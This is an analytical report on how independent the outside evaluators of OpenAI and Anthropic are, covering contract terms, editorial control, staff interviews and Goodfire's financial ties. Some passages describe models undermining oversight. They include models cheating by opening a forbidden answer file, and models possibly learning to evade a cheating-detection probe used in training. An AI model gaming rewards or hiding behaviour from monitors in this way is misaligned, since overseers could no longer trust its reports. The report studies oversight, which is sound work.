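METR's work for OpenAI in 2025 is an example of a strong approval right in practice. OpenAI was about to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone retrain the model for harmful purposes. To see how far an attacker could get, OpenAI tried *malicious fine-tuning*, deliberately training the model to be more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity. METR reviewed the method.

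OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, or additional tests. The recommendations also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible for OpenAI to carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

Within those limits, the review seems to have been useful. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's table adds up to eight, presumably because METR classed one of the urgent items as only partly addressed. In that item, METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model's capabilities are "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety framework treats them as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were.

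A nondisclosure agreement required METR to send its post to OpenAI "for review and approval". METR disclosed this at the top of the post and said that the process had not changed its conclusions. However, METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft from its discussion of the missing criteria, because drafts were confidential.

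The edit was small, but it concerned the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met. Readers know about it only because METR could mention it in a footnote. Because OpenAI released the weights, outsiders can repeat much of the fine-tuning, but they can't compare the results with thresholds that OpenAI has not published.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

METR had more freedom in August 2026, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, again without payment from OpenAI. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, did the work. According to Reuters, the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

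Under the original plan, they would have written their report from less complete records. They got the rest because they noticed the gaps and OpenAI let them return. An interpretability team could find it harder to notice missing material, since it can tell little from a folder of activations about what else the lab recorded.

Even six days was short for the amount of material. Mother Jones quotes the investigators' admission that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. Access therefore also depends on time on site, and a lab that opens every file for only two days still gives investigators little access.

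OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood disclosed that they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. Changes of emphasis are hard for outsiders to judge, because a report can keep every finding and still leave readers less worried.

### The talks over editorial control

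When the labs promised embedded evaluators in September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. But two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both labs were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

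The two companies answered differently. Anthropic said that this was not an accurate description of *all* its discussions, so it may have been accurate for some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together.

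OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluation firm may need the lab's consent to publish confidential information. This can be consistent with OpenAI's answer, but how much the firm can publish then depends on who decides what is confidential.

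Anthropic's policy is understandable, since the company is giving outsiders access to its systems. But it also means that a new evaluator has to earn editorial freedom from the company it is examining, and may suspect that a harsh first report would delay that freedom. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, would presumably start under these terms. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

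The labs were also discussing whether to have their own employees watch the embedded teams at work, and whether to ban evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to individuals, evaluation organizations would need more staff. If it applied to whole organizations, each would depend on one lab at a time and lose much of the protection of working with several.

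### OpenAI's three agreements side by side

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors. The table applies the checklist to three of them. The fourth, Goodfire, needs separate treatment because its agreement differs from the others.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or OpenAI's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good |
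| Duration | Four months | Still to ask | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Queries to selected models and checkpoints; relevant code, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Outputs from the run's checkpoints; records of training, tests and monitoring | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI; selected tests; many transcripts |
| Team and interviewees | OpenAI picks the interviewees, and Apollo can suggest names | Still to ask | OpenAI approves both |
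| What OpenAI can keep out | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Disclosure of limits | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Still to ask | Will list its requests for more access and OpenAI's answers |
| Reports | Two public reports | Still to ask | One public report, with a full version for a board committee |

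*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI chose the run that METR will examine, although METR can set its own priorities within it. The largest run is a sensible choice, since it may well produce the most capable model. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment, and thezvi reports that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

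Apollo has a broader subject and will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the agreement limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Apollo would find it hard to detect a problem outside those limits. thezvi points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was one of the main jobs Anthropic had described for embedded evaluators.

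The access described for these three assessors is less than an interpretability team would need. They can read what the models write, and Transluce can also read the raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Apollo can also inspect some of the code and training data. This is far more than a customer gets, but querying a checkpoint does not reveal its activations. Only Goodfire has the job of analysing the models' internals, so none of the other three is obviously able to check its work.

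Transluce, a US nonprofit that accepts no payment for the pilot, has published the clearest terms. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that it has editorial control of its report, apart from the restrictions in the table. It can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. The announcement does not specify who may end the pilot early.

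The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. ITPro has reported that OpenAI will not release its next Astra model because of safety worries. If Transluce found a problem in a model like that, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public. The committee will receive the unredacted report, which makes it harder for executives to hide a finding, but the committee is part of the organization being examined.

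Transluce's staff will work on site with devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so OpenAI can presumably see much of what they test. Confidential testing is possible in some cases. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who wrote, in connection with a privately administered benchmark, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts would not be enough to keep a whole investigation private, but it would at least stop a lab from preparing its model for those tests.

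Apollo's right to publish its conclusions is also limited, because OpenAI can redact confidential evidence for them. Readers then have to trust Apollo's conclusions, so they need to know more about its ties to OpenAI, including its fee. Apollo and OpenAI have also done joint research on OpenAI's training against *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. If OpenAI used the results of that research in the models under review, Apollo would be partly checking its own work.

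Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limitations an essential part of the deal. Apollo may need to use that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that researchers at the AI safety group Nightingale were concerned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to settle the questions it had set out to answer.

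An assessor in that position can decline to give a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Whatever Apollo's reason, the public entry prevents anyone from mistaking the lack of an assessment for a favorable one.

### Speaking to staff, and the dismissals

OpenAI's terms are strictest about conversations with its employees. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the parties call *attestation*, or if Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

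Attestation protects OpenAI from an employee who is mistaken or knows only part of the story, but it is more worrying when combined with the rules on who may speak. OpenAI picks which staff Apollo can interview. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee could hardly report a problem quietly this way. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on its list.

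Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to speak to employees. She values these interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. An interpretability team would need them too, since an engineer who knows that a checkpoint came from a failed experiment could save the team weeks of work on the wrong model.

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October makes these rules look worse. OpenAI says the reason was breaches of its information policies, while Korbak and Balesni say it was their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and thezvi reports that all three researchers were closely involved in that investigation.

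Balesni also described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in their access during his last week at the company, although Altman had already publicly promised them employee-like access. He wrote that when he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", nobody had a good answer.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to pass information to outsiders can break a confidentiality rule in doing so, especially if the rule is vague. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI treated the three researchers fairly without knowing what they shared. Unless OpenAI has told them, current employees don't know either, yet they have to decide how frankly to answer an assessor's questions. A cautious employee would probably say less than before, even if every dismissal was justified.

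### How much secrecy can justify

Altman promised "employee-like access", but the November agreements do not provide it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

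The labs have secrets worth protecting. METR has a team inside Anthropic while it examines OpenAI's largest training run, so OpenAI's fear that knowledge might reach a rival is reasonable even if everyone at METR is scrupulous. Security is a better argument for limiting outside access, because every outsider who can use a lab's systems gives thieves another person to target. This matters most for interpretability, which can require access to a model's weights, because anyone who stole those would have the model itself.

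Employees are also an odd standard for an outsider's access, because they can read company messages and talk freely to colleagues but generally can't publish what they learn. An outsider with both an employee's access and the right to publish would have more freedom than almost anyone who works at the lab. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it should restrict one or the other.

Even so, secrecy justifies some restrictions much better than others. It is a good reason to screen assessors, keep weights on the lab's own machines and remove code from reports. It is a weaker reason to ban publishing any results about an internal model, since a report could describe a failure without explaining how OpenAI built the model. One of Reuters' sources said information that labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. The deletion of METR's comparison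 of two drafts is a mild example of a restriction that secrecy justifies less well. A company needs some privacy for its drafts, but it is hard to see what a competitor could have gained from that passage.

Labs also have reasons for secrecy besides competition. Both Anthropic and OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced the agreements, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An assessor's frank report could become evidence in such a case. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, which should rule out the worst abuse. But OpenAI decides which information is a trade secret, and Apollo can't easily challenge that decision about a document it has never seen.

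## A worked case: Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability tools, has ties to two frontier labs. Anthropic bought a small stake in it in 2025. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the whole company in 2026, and that November agreed to let Goodfire's researchers study OpenAI's models during training. Goodfire would probably be an early candidate to conduct an interpretability audit of either lab. Anthropic's stake breaks the clearest rule in financial auditing but probably has little effect on Goodfire's judgment. The ties to OpenAI could affect that judgment much more.

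### Funding and products

Contrary Research, a research site run by an investment firm, traces Goodfire to March 2024, when Tom McGrath left Google and set out to make interpretability "useful" by starting a company. McGrath had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. His co-founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from a recruiting start-up. Goodfire is a *public benefit corporation*, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its purpose is to advance understanding of AI systems, but this purpose does not oblige it to publish what it finds in a customer's model.

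Start-ups usually sell shares in rounds: a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. The table lists Goodfire's rounds and its later dealings with OpenAI.

| Date | Event | Sum | Link to a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners | $7 million | Menlo Ventures invested through the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic |
| April 2025 | Series A, led by Menlo Ventures | $50 million | Anthropic invested directly, reportedly $1 million |
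| February 2026 | Series B, led by B Capital | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | The announcement does not name Anthropic |
| Summer 2026 | Talks about a purchase or partnership | Over $5 billion, reportedly | OpenAI made the approach; no purchase followed |
| November 2026 | Agreement to work inside OpenAI | Still to ask | OpenAI gives Goodfire access to models in training |

The tie created by the seed investment is easy to miss. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) listed Menlo Ventures among the investors but did not mention the Anthology Fund or Anthropic. Menlo mentioned the connection on its website eight months later, in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). The same page announced that Menlo partner Deedy Das was joining Goodfire's board. Menlo also invests in Anthropic, so an Anthropic investor helps govern Goodfire.

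Anthropic's investment in Goodfire's Series A was its first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo. The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying a report by The Information, put the sum at $1 million, 2% of the round. Goodfire's Series B announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, names nine investors "and others". Anthropic is not one of the nine, so it may have bought more shares as one of the unnamed investors, kept its stake, or sold it.

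Goodfire's first major product was Ember, a platform that lets developers see which concepts are active inside a model and change them. By early 2026 the company was selling a broader set of tools for inspecting models, altering their behaviour and monitoring them in use. It was also putting more effort into training. In one project it used interpretability signals to halve a language model's *hallucinations*, false statements presented as fact. Its partners included Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, so Goodfire does not depend on frontier labs alone for work.

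OpenAI's interest dates from the summer of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive raised the idea of buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. That price was at least four times Goodfire's Series B valuation. OpenAI could have afforded it, since investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). The two sides did not agree on a purchase.

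### Estimating Anthropic's stake

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* gives no valuation for the company. The estimate here assumes that it was worth $200–300 million after the round, which would mean that the new investors received between a sixth and a quarter of the shares. Anthropic's $1 million would then have bought:

$1 million ÷ $300 million = 0.33%, up to $1 million ÷ $200 million = 0.5%

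The Series B reduced this percentage because Goodfire issued new shares. If the $1.25 billion valuation includes the new money, the new investors received 12% of the company ($150 million ÷ $1.25 billion) and everyone else's stake shrank to 88% of its previous size. Anthropic would have kept about 0.29–0.44%, worth roughly $4–6 million at the Series B valuation and $15–22 million at a $5 billion valuation.

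Anthropic would have made an excellent investment if it gained 15 to 22 times its money, but the gain could hardly matter to its finances. At the lab's $965 billion valuation, $22 million is about 0.002% of the company, equivalent to $23 for a household worth $1 million.

The estimate could be too high, because Goodfire has probably issued shares to employees and so diluted Anthropic's stake, or too low, if Anthropic made an unannounced purchase in the Series B. Its most important omission is the Anthology Fund, because seed investors pay much less per share. If the fund invested $1 million when Goodfire was worth $30 million, it would have owned 3.3% at first and about 2.3% after a Series A at $250 million and the Series B. At a $5 billion valuation, its share would be worth about $117 million, at least five times Anthropic's direct stake.

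Anthropic's share of that sum would depend on whose money the fund invests and how the two partners divide the profits. Anyone relying on Goodfire's independence should ask Menlo about both before worrying about the $1 million.

### Goodfire as an auditor of Anthropic

Rule 2-01 would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic while Anthropic held shares in Goodfire, but Anthropic could easily fix this by selling them. The sale would not remove the Anthology Fund's holding or Menlo's board seat. Under the rule's general standard, Goodfire would have to persuade an informed outsider that neither affected its work.

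Anthropic's stake seems to give it little power over Goodfire. With less than half a percent of the votes, Anthropic cannot replace the chief executive, and Goodfire raised three times as much in its Series B as in the round that Anthropic joined. Anthropic is also a less obvious customer than OpenAI, because it has its own large interpretability team. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses *probes*, small models that detect a particular concept in a larger model's activations, to catch problems before an answer reaches the user. By the incentive condition, then, Goodfire would gain little by hiding a flaw in Claude.

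Goodfire could still lose some goodwill. Dario Amodei endorsed its field of research in the Series A announcement, and a start-up selling a new technology values praise from the head of a frontier lab. Goodfire also has personal ties to the labs. Nick Cammarata, one of its best-known researchers, helped start OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. The accountants' international code would treat a friendship between the two as a familiarity threat, which Goodfire could handle by keeping Cammarata out of any review of Olah's work.

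Goodfire might also be biased against Anthropic, because since November it has worked closely with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which might welcome a harsh report on Claude. Even if nobody at Goodfire would change a finding to please OpenAI, Anthropic could reasonably object to an examiner that helps OpenAI train its models. Rule 2-01 doesn't specifically ban working for a client's competitor, and large accounting firms routinely do so. But those firms have many clients in each industry, while Goodfire would have very few to choose from.

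Goodfire has not announced a contract to examine Anthropic's models, so the two companies could still agree on good terms for scope and publication. Goodfire would presumably need Anthropic's approval for its early reports, as Anthropic's policy requires of new evaluators. That requirement would restrict what the public learned far more directly than a 0.4% stake would.

### Whether the OpenAI work is an audit

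OpenAI calls Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce embedded assessors, but Goodfire's assignment differs from the others'. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models in order to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

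Goodfire calls the focus of the work "model forensics". A training run can last weeks, and a model may begin to cheat partway through without any sign in its answers. Reading the activations at successive checkpoints might show when the cheating began and which internal signals came with it. OpenAI's staff could then look at what the model was training on at that point. This could be very useful to OpenAI, and a good contractor would do it.

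Goodfire is a tool vendor and research partner here, under the roles set out at the start of this report. An auditor would have a duty to give people outside the company a conclusion, and Apollo has at least agreed to report publicly on specific claims. Goodfire has no comparable duty to tell the public whether OpenAI's controls work. The blogger thezvi welcomed the extra help for OpenAI but concluded that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

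The label matters because OpenAI counts the whole programme towards the outside check on its controls called for in the White House Accord. Goodfire's work seems closer to improving those controls than to assessing them from outside. OpenAI therefore appears to have at most three independent checks rather than four, and those three are narrow.

### Goodfire as an auditor of OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI later asked Goodfire for a real audit, with criteria and a public conclusion. No report suggests that OpenAI owns any of Goodfire, so the ban on a client investing in its auditor would not apply. But an informed outsider could wonder whether the purchase talks were over. Goodfire would have to disclose when the talks ended and whether OpenAI had kept any right to make another offer.

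The work that began in November would be a much clearer obstacle. If Goodfire helped OpenAI debug a training run and then audited the resulting model, it would be reviewing its own work. Its researchers would also have spent months doing a job that OpenAI's employees might otherwise do, and Rule 2-01's general considerations include whether an auditor has acted as the client's employee. Goodfire could perhaps audit an unrelated model, but frontier labs reuse data, code and training methods across models, so it would be hard to find one that its advice had not affected.

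Interpretability adds a technical form of self-review that accountants do not face. On 5 November, Goodfire presented a training method that uses probes as part of the reward. In one test, researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces this sort of cheating.

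If a lab penalized a model each time a probe for cheating activated, the model might learn not to cheat, or it might learn to cheat in a way the probe does not detect. The probe would not activate in either case, so an auditor that ran it on the finished model could not tell which had happened. The auditor would need a different method that had not been used in training, and the firm that sold the probe would have an incentive to think this extra work unnecessary. Nobody has reported that OpenAI will train models this way, though better alignment is one of the stated aims of its work with Goodfire.

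Goodfire also names Microsoft as a partner, and financial rules might treat Microsoft as part of OpenAI. If they do, ordinary professional services to Microsoft might be acceptable, but a joint product would not be.

On the contract checklist, Goodfire's terms are less informative than those of the other assessors. Mother Jones called them the vaguest of the four and questioned what Goodfire's "deep access" to models and systems meant. The stated purpose covers training runs but doesn't specify which ones, or whether OpenAI or Goodfire chooses them. Goodfire could keep its promise to publish by releasing a new method and several successful repairs, while a serious flaw that OpenAI had not fixed stayed confidential.

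OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing "cool off periods". A cooling-off period would be particularly useful for Goodfire if it stopped OpenAI from buying the company, or hiring the embedded researchers, for about a year after the work ended. Anyone deciding whether to rely on Goodfire has reason to ask if the protocol includes these restrictions.

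OpenAI has its own reason to be careful, because a Menlo partner sits on Goodfire's board and Menlo runs a fund with Anthropic. Directors normally hear about a company's contracts but not the activations of a customer's model, and Anthropic's tiny stake gives it no obvious way to get them. Even so, OpenAI might use the connection to justify keeping Goodfire away from its most sensitive work, which would weaken any later audit.

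### The stake, the contract or a purchase

Three ties could make Goodfire reluctant to publish a harsh report: Anthropic's investment, its work for OpenAI, and the chance of selling the company to OpenAI. Rough figures help compare them. OpenAI's payments to Goodfire, if any, are not public, so the table assumes $10 million a year. It also assumes a 5% chance that OpenAI would return with a $5 billion offer, and that a harsh report would eliminate that chance.

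| What Goodfire could lose | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Another investment from Anthropic | The same sum as in 2025 | $1 million |
| The work for OpenAI | $10 million a year for three years | $30 million |
| A sale to OpenAI | 5% of the $3.75 billion difference between the offer and the Series B valuation | about $188 million |

On these figures, Anthropic's stake hardly matters. The order of the other two is less certain than it appears in the table. Investors often value a growing software company at many times its annual revenue. At 20 times revenue, losing a $10 million contract would reduce Goodfire's value by $200 million, about as much as losing a small chance of a sale would.

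Goodfire also turned the purchase down. Its managers thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run, according to IT之家. Managers who believed that would not regard losing a sale of the company as a loss of $3.75 billion, or perhaps as a loss at all. Their employees and investors may see it differently. An engineer who labels the features might own 0.1% of the shares, which would be worth $1.25 million at the Series B valuation and $5 million at OpenAI's price.

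The contract therefore seems the most important tie for now, because it is current and Goodfire has chosen to build its business on such customers. A purchase would become more important if talks resumed or Goodfire ran short of money, but neither seems urgent, since the company has raised $207 million in the three rounds. That money also makes it easier to survive losing one customer. But its investors expect growth, and a frontier lab is the customer most likely to convince the next investor that the tools work.

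If Goodfire were an auditor, it would also have difficulty meeting the international code's 15% limit. With $10 million a year from OpenAI, it would need total fee income of about $67 million a year. Investors' money would not count towards that total.

The incentive condition also depends on the cost of exposure, where a vendor differs most from an auditor. An auditor sells credibility, so clients have little reason to hire one that hid a flaw. Goodfire's customers buy working tools, and some may even value its discretion. Suppose that reporting a flaw would cost Goodfire $200 million in company value and that the chance of exposure is 30%, as in the earlier example. Staying silent would pay unless exposure cost Goodfire more than $667 million, over half of its Series B valuation. A scandal is more likely to do that much damage to a company known for honest audits than to one that sells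 software for debugging models.

### A tool vendor's interest in its own tools

Goodfire would have a conflict of interest even if a government paid for the audit and no lab owned a share of the company. It sells interpretability tools, so it gains when those tools appear to work. This would not necessarily bias it in the lab's favor, because finding a dramatic hidden flaw would be good publicity for its methods. A confident clean report would also reassure customers. An inconclusive result would be bad for Goodfire, even though a careful, honest audit in such a young field will often be inconclusive.

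Interpretability leaves much room for judgment, as a recent dispute over how much researchers can interpret shows. On 15 October 2026 Cammarata published an essay arguing that neural networks are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. One of his examples was a *neuron*, a single unit in a network, that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken such neurons as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata argued that this one detects pointed objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann or a snail.

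He then returned to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. With newer AI tools, he examined a random sample of 500 and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The sample's margin of error, about four percentage points, is too small to explain the change. The result depends on what counts as a main meaning and who decides. Even if he is right, roughly 92,000 neurons in a small, old model would lack one main meaning.

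For a newer open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata gave a figure of about 90%, but he was counting "neuron poles" rather than whole neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi praised the essay as an important contribution but warned against treating the jump from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the more basic problem that understanding some of what a neuron does may not give a complete picture, and that a harmless neuron could take part in a harmful plan when active with others. An auditor looking for hidden objectives would have to rule out that possibility.

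OpenAI employees were among the most enthusiastic readers, and one wrote that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that many of them did not work on interpretability, while several people who did were calmer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman had been especially interested in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire. Cammarata's employer had much to gain from the optimistic reading at the time, though none of this suggests that he bent his results. Goodfire would have the same incentive if it had to tell the public how much of an OpenAI model it had understood.

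Goodfire has tested training with probes only on models about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems, according to Booth. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the probes more reliable. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI could give it a chance to test this. If the probes worked badly there, an independent auditor would have to report it, but a vendor would have good commercial reasons to treat it as something to fix in the next version.

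Nonprofit researchers also favor their own methods, and they can lose a paper or a grant when a method fails. Goodfire has more at stake because its investors have put in more than $200 million, expecting interpretability to become a product. Readers of its reports on models should check how much the tools failed to explain, and whether a simpler method, such as searching the training data, would have found the same thing.

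### The case for Goodfire's involvement

Anthropic said it invested because mechanistic interpretability is "among the best bets" for turning opaque models into ones people can understand and steer. The size of the investment, $1 million, fits that explanation, because controlling Goodfire would have taken far more money and a lab seeking a large profit would have bought more shares. Goodfire probably benefited more from Anthropic's name than from its money.

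Goodfire's decision to remain independent of OpenAI also counts in its favour, though its managers reportedly made it for commercial reasons. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, rival labs might have lost a supplier, and the public could not have heard from its researchers as outsiders. Selling to several developers would also make Goodfire less dependent on each of them, as long as no single lab provided most of its income.

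The best argument for the November agreement is that interpretability researchers can do little with a closed model from outside the lab. ITPro quotes OpenAI's hope that outside assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Goodfire is a good candidate. In 2025 its staff included McGrath, Cammarata and Lee Sharkey, a pioneer in the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. In February 2026 the company described how it had recorded activations from a model with a trillion parameters. If its researchers catch a model learning to cheat halfway through a training run, OpenAI can stop the run before anyone uses the model, which would be valuable even if the public never heard about it.

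Sharkey also co-founded Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors. The field is small enough that the people best qualified to check Goodfire's work may be former colleagues of its staff.

Security is a reasonable worry when outsiders work with unreleased models. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that an independent audit of the company's security controls found no exceptions, and customers can ask for the full report. Goodfire seems to recognize that buyers would prefer an outside auditor's opinion to a company's own assurance.

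Goodfire's work on open models could give outsiders another way to check its claims. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's published training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. Anyone could download the same materials and try to reproduce the results. Outsiders could not do this with Goodfire's work at OpenAI. If Goodfire publishes a success there, only employees of Goodfire, which sells the tools, or OpenAI, which trained the model, will be able to confirm it.

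## Choosing funding and safeguards that reduce dependence

No single change would remove all of Goodfire's ties. Anthropic could sell its shares, but Goodfire would still want to keep OpenAI as a customer. If a foundation paid for the work instead, OpenAI would still decide which models Goodfire could access. Safeguards therefore have to match the ties that matter in each case.

| Remedy | Tie it cuts | Tie it leaves | Who has used or required it |
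|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing ties | None, though outsiders can judge them | All | METR and SecureBio; Illinois from 2028 |
| Declining to audit an investor | The lab's stake in the auditor | Fees and access | Illinois from 2028; Apollo Research, for individual staff |
| Separating consulting from auditing | Self-review, and income from other services | The audit fee and access | Accountants; California, for self-review, from 2029 |
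| Capping income from one lab | Reliance on that lab | Reliance on labs as a group | Accountants, under the international code and EU law |
| Refusing lab money | Fees and grants | Access, and often free tokens | METR |
| Philanthropic or government funding | Fees | Access, plus a new tie to the funder | METR; the UK's AI Security Institute |
| A pooled fund that assigns auditors | The lab's power to choose and pay its auditor | Access | The pollution trial in Gujarat |
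| Rotation | Familiarity, and the hope of renewal | Access, and the hope of work elsewhere | Accountants |
| A second team that repeats the analysis | None, but hiding a flaw becomes riskier | All | The pollution trial in Gujarat |

### Remedies an organization can adopt by itself

Disclosure takes very little effort. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. In its answers, SecureBio disclosed that it had narrowed its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model to fit the short time available. But disclosing this did not get SecureBio more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to WFAE, and he expects the problem to get worse.

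If an interpretability company declines to audit its investors, each lab that invests leaves it with one fewer lab to audit. If there were six frontier labs, a start-up partly owned by one of them could still audit the other five, but with three as investors it could audit only half the field. A company that hopes to do audits should therefore consider this before it accepts a lab's money.

A company can also keep consulting and auditing apart by never doing both for the same lab. It could sell tools to OpenAI and audit Google, for example. But it would then be unable to sell tools to any lab it audits. On the figures assumed earlier, an audit might bring in $600,000 and a tool contract $10 million a year, so few vendors would choose the audit unless a law or a funder gave them a reason to.

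A lab can influence the text of an evaluation even when it pays nothing for it. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final version. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding. Outside funding is better for independence than a fee, but charitable donors would be paying to check a company that could easily afford to cover the work itself.

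### What the new laws count as independent

Lawmakers disagree about whether a lab may own part of its auditor.

| Law or code | Status | May the lab pay? | Would a lab's equity stake bar the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, if pay does not depend on the results | Yes, whatever its size |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration begins in 2029 | Yes, reasonable compensation | If it would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
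| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Yes, at market rates, if pay does not depend on the results | Not expressly; a state agency will set the criteria |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill before House committees | Still to ask | Still to ask |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code linked to the AI Act | Still to ask | Still to ask |

Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must hire an auditor annually to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls.

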